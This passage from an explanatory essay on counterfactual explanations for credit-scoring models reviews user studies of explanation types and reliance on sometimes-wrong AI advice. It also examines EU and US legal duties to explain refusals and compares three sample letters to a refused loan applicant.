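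The results don't support the abstract's claim of the "superiority of interval explanations over other tested explanation types". Intervals beat no explanation, but the three explanation types did not differ significantly from one another, as the paper acknowledges. The gap between intervals and points was only 0.041, and the published p-values imply a standard error of about 0.07, so chance could easily have produced it. Compared with no explanation, intervals fell just inside the usual threshold for significance and points just outside.

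The claim that intervals improved understanding of the model is also doubtful. Röber and colleagues treat the price errors in the first block as a measure of understanding. But participants could see the AI's price, so they could have reduced their errors by staying closer to it, without knowing how the AI reached it. The second block is a better test because it hid the AI's price until participants had guessed it, and no explanation helped in that block.

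The interval group relied on the AI more in the third block, but more reliance isn't necessarily better. Participants tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves, so choosing the AI more often probably helped them in this experiment. But the researchers didn't vary the AI's accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show whether intervals would have led people to rely on a bad model just as readily.

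The experiment therefore modestly supports showing a range instead of nothing. It gives no reason to prefer a single value to a range, and the point estimates slightly favour the range.

### Deciding with a model that is sometimes wrong

*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) tested people with AI advice that was sometimes wrong. The 288 participants practised on eight loan applications, then accepted or rejected another eight. The AI was wrong about three of the second eight, although the interface gave its general accuracy as 83 per cent. One group worked without the AI, and another saw its recommendation, confidence and general accuracy. Four more groups saw all of this plus one type of explanation each: three similar applications, SHAP values, an if-then rule, or three counterfactuals from DiCE.

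Cau and Spano expected SHAP values to lead to the most accurate decisions. Because they were testing several hypotheses, they required a p-value below 0.01, and neither SHAP values (p = 0.035) nor counterfactuals (p = 0.015) met that threshold. They nevertheless report in the abstract that counterfactuals improved accuracy, based on analyses they had not planned. Those analyses suggest that people shown counterfactuals were somewhat better at telling right advice from wrong, which would be valuable if a new experiment confirmed it.

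Participants also rated counterfactuals as less understandable than SHAP values. Those who saw counterfactuals rated the AI's recommendation, confidence and accuracy as less understandable than did those who saw the same information without an explanation. In the experiment on alcohol limits, however, people preferred counterfactuals to causal explanations. The format probably accounts for much of the difference, because the alcohol app gave one sentence about one feature, while the loan interface showed three altered applications with eleven features each.

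With all the groups that had the AI's help taken together, participants agreed with its advice as follows:

| Advice | Stated confidence | Share who agreed, by application |
|---|---|---|
| Right | High | 85% and 90% |
| Right | Low | 44%, 56% and 71% |
| Wrong | High | 73% and 85% |
| Wrong | Low | 72% |

On average, people agreed with correct advice 69 per cent of the time and with wrong advice 77 per cent of the time. They made the correct decision in 52 per cent of cases, while the AI alone would have been correct in 62.5 per cent. Cau and Spano deliberately included an unusually large number of cases where the AI was wrong, so these figures don't show how well people would do in ordinary use. They do show that an agreement rate is a poor measure of the quality of decisions.

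Warren and colleagues tested contrastive rules in an experiment with a simulated app that recommended insulin doses. The rules made people feel that they understood the app better, but did not help them predict what it would do. People tended to follow the app even when it was wrong.

In a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis found that explanations based on examples or features generally did not improve appropriate reliance. Cognitive forcing worked better. It requires people to think for themselves, for example by having them decide before they see the AI's decision. Each of these findings rests on only a few experiments, and 20 of the 22 used people without relevant expertise, so an experienced loan officer might behave differently.

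### What people want from a counterfactual

Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, looked at what satisfaction depends on. In their data, 206 people each rated 30 counterfactual explanations on overall satisfaction and seven criteria. In one, a woman with a high-school education needed a bachelor's degree to earn an above-average salary. After excluding ten participants for poor-quality answers, the researchers estimated how much satisfaction rose with each extra point on a criterion when the other six stayed the same:

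| Criterion | Change in satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Trust that the change would bring about the outcome | +0.36 |
| Feasibility of the change | +0.36 |
| Completeness | +0.17 |
| Complexity, from too simple to too complex | +0.08 |
| Consistency | +0.07 |
| Fairness | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Understandability | −0.07 |

The two leading criteria are whether a person can make the change and whether it will work. Telling A to earn 54 could fail both, because A may be unable to earn that much and the extra income may bring extra debt.

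People who like an explanation tend to rate it highly on everything, so the seven ratings overlap heavily and the table shouldn't be read as a list of causes. The overlap probably explains the negative number for understandability, since people are unlikely to prefer confusing explanations. Without feasibility and trust, the remaining criteria still accounted for 58 per cent of the variation in satisfaction, compared with 76 per cent for all seven.

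Completeness came third. This fits an experiment by Zemla and colleagues, cited by Domnich and colleagues, in which people preferred explanations of everyday events that gave several causes to those that gave only one. A search that changes as few features as possible may produce explanations that people find incomplete.

Satisfaction is also hard to predict from the standard measures of a counterfactual's quality. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, 167 people rated 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Liedeker and colleagues compared the ratings with seven automated measures, including distance from the instance, number of features changed and distance to real cases. Across all 85, only the trust score had a statistically significant correlation with overall quality, and it was weak (about 0.3). The other correlations were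 below 0.1. Some were stronger within single datasets, but they varied between datasets. Combining the measures helped little. The study was too small to detect modest relationships, but a measure only modestly related to people's judgements would be a poor substitute for asking them.

### Personal costs

People may disagree with a standard distance because they find different changes difficult. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, give each feature a weight for how hard a particular person finds it to change:

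personal distance = the sum, over all features k, of wₖ × |xₖ − x′ₖ| / rangeₖ

Suppose A finds it very hard to raise income (a weight of 5), moderately hard to cut debt (1) and fairly easy to settle the bill (0.5), and couldn't raise income by more than 20 per cent. The ranges come from the bank's ten applicants.

| Counterfactual | Distance with equal weights | A's personal distance | Within A's limit? |
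|---|---|---|---|
| Income 54 | 0.40 | 2.00 | no |
| Debt 8, bill settled | 1.40 | 0.90 | yes |
| Income 40, debt 10, bill settled | 1.32 | 1.02 | yes |

The nearest counterfactual with equal weights is the one A can't achieve, but with A's own weights it is cutting the debt to 8 and settling the bill.

The researchers began with a pilot in which 20 people compared two ways for a refused applicant to get a loan. One option was closer to the applicant's current situation with equal weights, and the other was closer with weights that the researchers had chosen for everybody. Participants picked the option that was closer with equal weights about 64 per cent of the time. The pilot included only pairs on which the two distances disagreed, so this figure doesn't measure how well ordinary distance matches preferences in general. It does show that guessing the weights can be worse than leaving them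 equal. One participant, for instance, would rather move from a private employer to a government job than ask for a smaller loan.

In the main study, 41 people took part in two interviews. In the first, each participant chose one option from each of 25 pairs, and the researchers used these choices to estimate that person's weights with the Bradley–Terry model. Rawal and Lakkaraju had proposed this approach but tested it only on simulated choices. In the second interview, participants chose between an option that was closer with equal weights and one that was closer with their own weights. They picked the one based on their own weights 80.2 per cent of the time.

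Choudhury and colleagues also tested how large a required change participants would accept, increasing it step by step until they refused. One person ruled out any income rise above 20 per cent because it would have meant changing jobs. Participants showed almost no preference for rounded figures, choosing them over exact ones 51 per cent of the time. People may still find an exact target harder to hit in practice.

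The researchers combined these results into a two-step model of how people choose. A person first discards any option that exceeds a personal limit, then picks the remaining option with the smallest personal distance. The model correctly predicted 27 of 32 choices (84 per cent), but those choices came from the same interviews the researchers had used to develop it. The participants were also a convenience sample imagining themselves as loan applicants. The evidence for personal weights is much stronger than the evidence for this model, because weights from one interview were tested in another.

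### What to show and what to test

The evidence suggests different designs for different readers:

| Reader | What to show | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| An applicant who wants a loan next time | A few short options, with ranges where possible, chosen after asking what the applicant can change and how hard it would be | Whether applicants can pick a plan that the model would approve and that they could carry out |
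| A loan officer who makes decisions with the model's help | The application first, then the model's advice and a brief explanation once the officer has made an initial decision | Decisions when the model is right and when it is wrong, counted separately |
| An auditor who needs to predict the model | Feature weights or rules as well as counterfactuals | Predictions for new cases, without the explanation in view |

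Asking applicants about their limits takes little effort, because a search can treat each limit as a fixed rule. Estimating personal weights takes longer. The 25 comparisons in the first interview were part of a session of about an hour, though that included explaining each choice. A bank could ask for a simple ranking instead.

Every test of whether explanations help needs a group that receives no explanation. Without one, a designer can't tell whether people learned from the explanation or just from practice. Participants' ratings of the explanations are also useful, since people may ignore an explanation they dislike, but they can't replace a test of what people do. The participants should resemble the real users, because Domnich and colleagues found that people with medical or machine-learning experience rated explanations differently from other people.

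Comparing two kinds of explanation requires far more participants than comparing one kind with no explanation. If the true difference between intervals and points in the house-price task is as small as the one Röber and colleagues observed, detecting it reliably would require more than 20 times as many participants, or over 5,000 people. Few designers could run such a test, and a difference that small would hardly matter to users. Designers can choose between points and intervals on other grounds, such as how much room for error the reader needs.

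## Deciding what to tell the person affected

The bank could truthfully tell A either "You would have got the loan with an income of €54,000" or "You would have got it with a debt of €8,000 and no unpaid bill." A would probably respond to the first by looking for a better-paid job and to the second by saving money to pay off the debt. If the bank sends only one of these sentences, it therefore steers A without saying anything false.

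Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that this gives lenders a new power over the people they refuse. Suppose, for example, that the bank charged 12 per cent interest to people who score between 40 and 49, and 7 per cent to people who score 50 or more. An income of 54 would get A the loan at 12 per cent, and A might never learn that a cheaper one existed. With an income of 48, a debt of 8 and no unpaid bill, A would qualify for the loan at 7 per cent. The bank could ask A which rate to aim for, decide what is best for A, or pick the rate that earns the bank the most.

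### What the advice takes for granted

A lender that recommends changing a feature assumes that the change corresponds to an action the applicant can take. But people can raise their income in several ways, which affect other features differently. If the lender also scores length of employment, an applicant who takes a better-paid job starts again from zero on that feature and may not get the loan. An applicant who waits for a raise instead gains on both features, and so needs less extra income than the lender stated.

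The lender also assumes that its records show how hard one change is compared with another. Barocas and colleagues imagine one lender whose data make $5,000 of income equivalent to a year in the same job, and a competitor whose data make it $10,000. The two lenders could give the same applicant different advice.

Most advice to loan applicants considers only the loan. Someone who needs a new job for its health insurance shouldn't stay in the old one because a lender recommended longer employment. A higher income has many other benefits, so it may be worth more effort than a change that helps only with credit. If the lender mentions only income and debt, an applicant may change jobs without knowing that length of employment also counts.

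The last assumptions concern the model, which has to stay the same until the applicant returns. Going further than recommended must also not hurt the applicant's chances. A model might score people who have been in their job for two to four years higher than those who have stayed for five or more, so an applicant could stay too long. Wachter and colleagues proposed that the law treat a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must keep even after updating its model. That would protect A from a higher cut-off, but not from the other problems.

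### Letting the person choose

A lender can offer the person several different counterfactuals. It can also provide an interactive tool that shows how the score responds to changes, as some credit companies already do. The experiments on personal weights support a third option, which is to ask people what they are unable or unwilling to change.

Barocas and colleagues warn that the more a lender shows, the easier it is to reconstruct the model. If A could see the score for a clean file at every whole-thousand debt from 5 to 20, those 16 trials would reveal the jump at 10. Firms that want to keep their models secret or prevent gaming may therefore refuse to provide tools for trying different inputs. Two or three counterfactuals in a letter reveal far less, so secrecy and gaming are weak excuses for sending only one.

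The other difficulty is privacy. To give advice that fits A's life, the bank might need to know about A's health, family and plans. Collecting this information would reduce the autonomy that the advice is meant to respect. People tell lawyers such things, but lawyers have a duty to act in their clients' interests, and lenders generally don't. Barocas and colleagues suggest exploring a similar duty for whoever provides the explanation. At a minimum, they want lenders to disclose how they choose what to tell people. Asking A which changes to rule out seems much less intrusive than collecting data, because A can rule out a higher income without giving a reason. But some people may not be able to list all their limits in advance.

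### European law

When a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects a person, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does.

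A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. Yet the information the agency later gave her suggested that her credit was very good. The Court held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets CK understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible.

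In one paragraph of the judgment, the Court comes close to endorsing counterfactuals. It says the Austrian court "could" find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This permits such an explanation but doesn't require it. A curve showing how the result changes with a single feature would also fit the wording, which doesn't specify which variations to describe. A bank shouldn't assume that any true counterfactual is enough. The Court held that the main purpose of the right is to let people express their view and contest the decision, and a sentence about income alone wouldn't tell A that the bank had also used the debt and the bill.

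Companies can't avoid the duty just by claiming a trade secret. They must give the disputed information to a court or supervisory authority, which weighs the interests in each case. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access when a trade secret was at stake.

The EU's AI Act also gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements (European Commission, *Article 86*). The right covers significant decisions based on systems that the Act lists as high-risk. According to Leaseurope, a leasing industry body, these include systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so it is likely to matter most when the GDPR right doesn't apply, for example when a loan officer makes the final decision with the model's help.

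It is less clear when Article 86 starts to help anyone. Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gave the date as 2 August 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the Act still became generally applicable then. But in July 2026 the European Union postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify systems such as credit scoring as high-risk. Article 86 was not postponed, but it depends on that classification. The amended Act also exempts most high-risk systems that enter service before December 2027, unless their design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, the amended Act means that Article 86 has applied since August 2026 but doesn't yet bind a private bank that uses an existing model. For now, A would do better to rely on the GDPR.

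### American law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to send an adverse action notice stating the "principal reasons". Lenders usually give no more than four. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. It may, however, write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

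Barocas and colleagues point out that principal reasons serve a different purpose from counterfactuals. A principal reason is something that counted heavily against the applicant, even if the applicant can't change it. A search for the easiest change tends to leave out features the applicant can't change, even race. That omission would be a serious failure in an American notice, since Congress intended the notices to discourage discrimination as well as inform applicants.

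The official interpretation of Regulation B gives two examples of how to choose the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people at or just above the passing score, or with the average for all applicants. Applicants 5 and 9, who scored 44 and 45, can serve as the first group:

| Part of the score | A's points | Average of Applicants 5 and 9 | A's shortfall | Average of all ten | A's shortfall |
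|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 38 | 50 | 12 | 46.5 | 8.5 |
| Debt | −14 | −10.5 | 3.5 | −11.8 | 2.2 |
| Bonus | 0 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Both methods rank income first and the missing bonus second. But the bonus depends on the debt and the bill together, and the examples don't show whether to name the debt or the bill in the notice.

Shanklin and colleagues explain that recent changes have left the duty to give reasons intact. In 2022 the regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, stated that lenders who use complex algorithms must still give accurate reasons. It withdrew this guidance in 2025 as part of a broader withdrawal. In 2026 it removed from Regulation B the "effects test", which had allowed a finding of discrimination based on a policy's results, without proof of intent. Lenders must still send notices, and they still may not treat applicants differently because of a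 protected characteristic.

### How one bank proposed to choose reasons

Shanklin and colleagues studied a procedure for choosing which reasons to give an applicant. Nair and colleagues developed it at the American bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for it. The procedure groups related features into factors that an applicant would recognise, such as credit history. It then uses Shapley values to divide the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile among these factors. The factors with the largest shares become the reasons.

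Shanklin and colleagues find good support in the law for comparing the applicant with somebody the bank would approve, because the notice has to explain why the bank refused the application rather than approving it. They also favour a reference near the approval cut-off, since the notice should show applicants where they fell short. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows this, but their illustration uses a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature.

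For A, even a reference near the cut-off leaves a lot undecided:

| Reference | Reference's score | Income | Debt | Bill | Reasons in a two-reason notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant R | 52 | −12 | −11 | −5 | income, debt |
| Applicant 5 | 44 | −2 | −13 | −5 | debt, unpaid bill |
| Applicant 9 | 45 | −22 | +1 | 0 | income only |

Applicants 5 and 9 are both just above the cut-off, yet the notices based on them give none of the same reasons. A bank could average over several such applicants, but it would still have to decide which ones to include.

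The law gives even less guidance on factors that work together. In an example by Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 points each to the short history and the heavy credit use, so a notice with two reasons names the missed payments and the inquiries. Correcting either of the unnamed factors would have lowered the score by more, because it would have removed all 4 points. If the record of credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

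Ranking factors by what each would change alone would leave out A's 10-point bonus, because no single change recovers it. Regulation B doesn't require lenders to state how much each factor contributed, so it also provides no rule for dividing a joint effect. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a bank using Shapley values still has to justify how it divides the effect, which seems right.

### Contesting a decision

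An applicant may want to challenge a refusal, not just do better next time. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), argues that explanations must make this possible. BEUC says people need to know which of their data a company used, for what purpose, and how the data led to the result. They should also be able to tell whether the company broke the rules, for example by using biased data or failing to have people supervise the system. BEUC wants companies to send explanations without being asked, and wants people who receive one to have a clear way to make a formal complaint. It warns that Article 86 of the EU AI Act could otherwise become a formality.

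BEUC argues from law and offers no evidence about what refused applicants do with explanations. It doesn't discuss counterfactuals specifically, but its argument reveals a weakness in them. A counterfactual takes both the data and the model's rules as given. If the unpaid bill in A's file belongs to someone else with the same name, the advice to earn €54,000 gives A no reason to check the file. It also gives A no opportunity to ask why an applicant with a clean file should lose ten extra points when their debt passes €10,000.

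### Three letters to A

The bank could send a ranked list of reasons, based on the comparison with R:

> We could not approve your loan. The main reasons, in order of importance, were your income, your debt and an unpaid bill.

This tells A which three entries to check and, if necessary, dispute. It comes closest to an American notice. But A can't tell how large a change the bank would need, or that the order of the entries depends on the reference, so A may pay only the bill.

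A letter with one counterfactual would be more precise:

> We would have approved your loan if your yearly income had been €54,000 and everything else in your application had been the same.

A now has an exact target and can judge whether it is achievable. However, A learns nothing about the debt or the bill, and the plan fails if the extra income brings extra debt. In the United States, this letter would probably omit a principal reason. In the EU, a court might find that it doesn't show which data the bank used.

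The bank could also describe two counterfactuals as ranges:

> We would have approved your loan in either of these cases:
>
> - Your yearly income was at least €54,000 and your debt was no more than €14,000.
> - Your yearly income was at least €38,000, your debt was no more than €8,000 and you had no unpaid bill.
>
> Paying the bill without reducing your debt would not have changed our decision.

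With this letter, A can choose between two plans and see what must not get worse meanwhile. A can also work out that if the bill is a mistake, correcting the file and paying off €6,000 would be enough. The letter leaves out combinations between the two plans, such as an income of 40 with a debt of 10 and no unpaid bill. It also doesn't explain why the bank treats debt as it does.

The third letter is the most useful for getting a loan, and an American bank could add the list of reasons to it. Any of the letters would be better if it also included the income, debt and bill on file, how to correct them or challenge the decision, and the date until which the bank will honour the stated figures.
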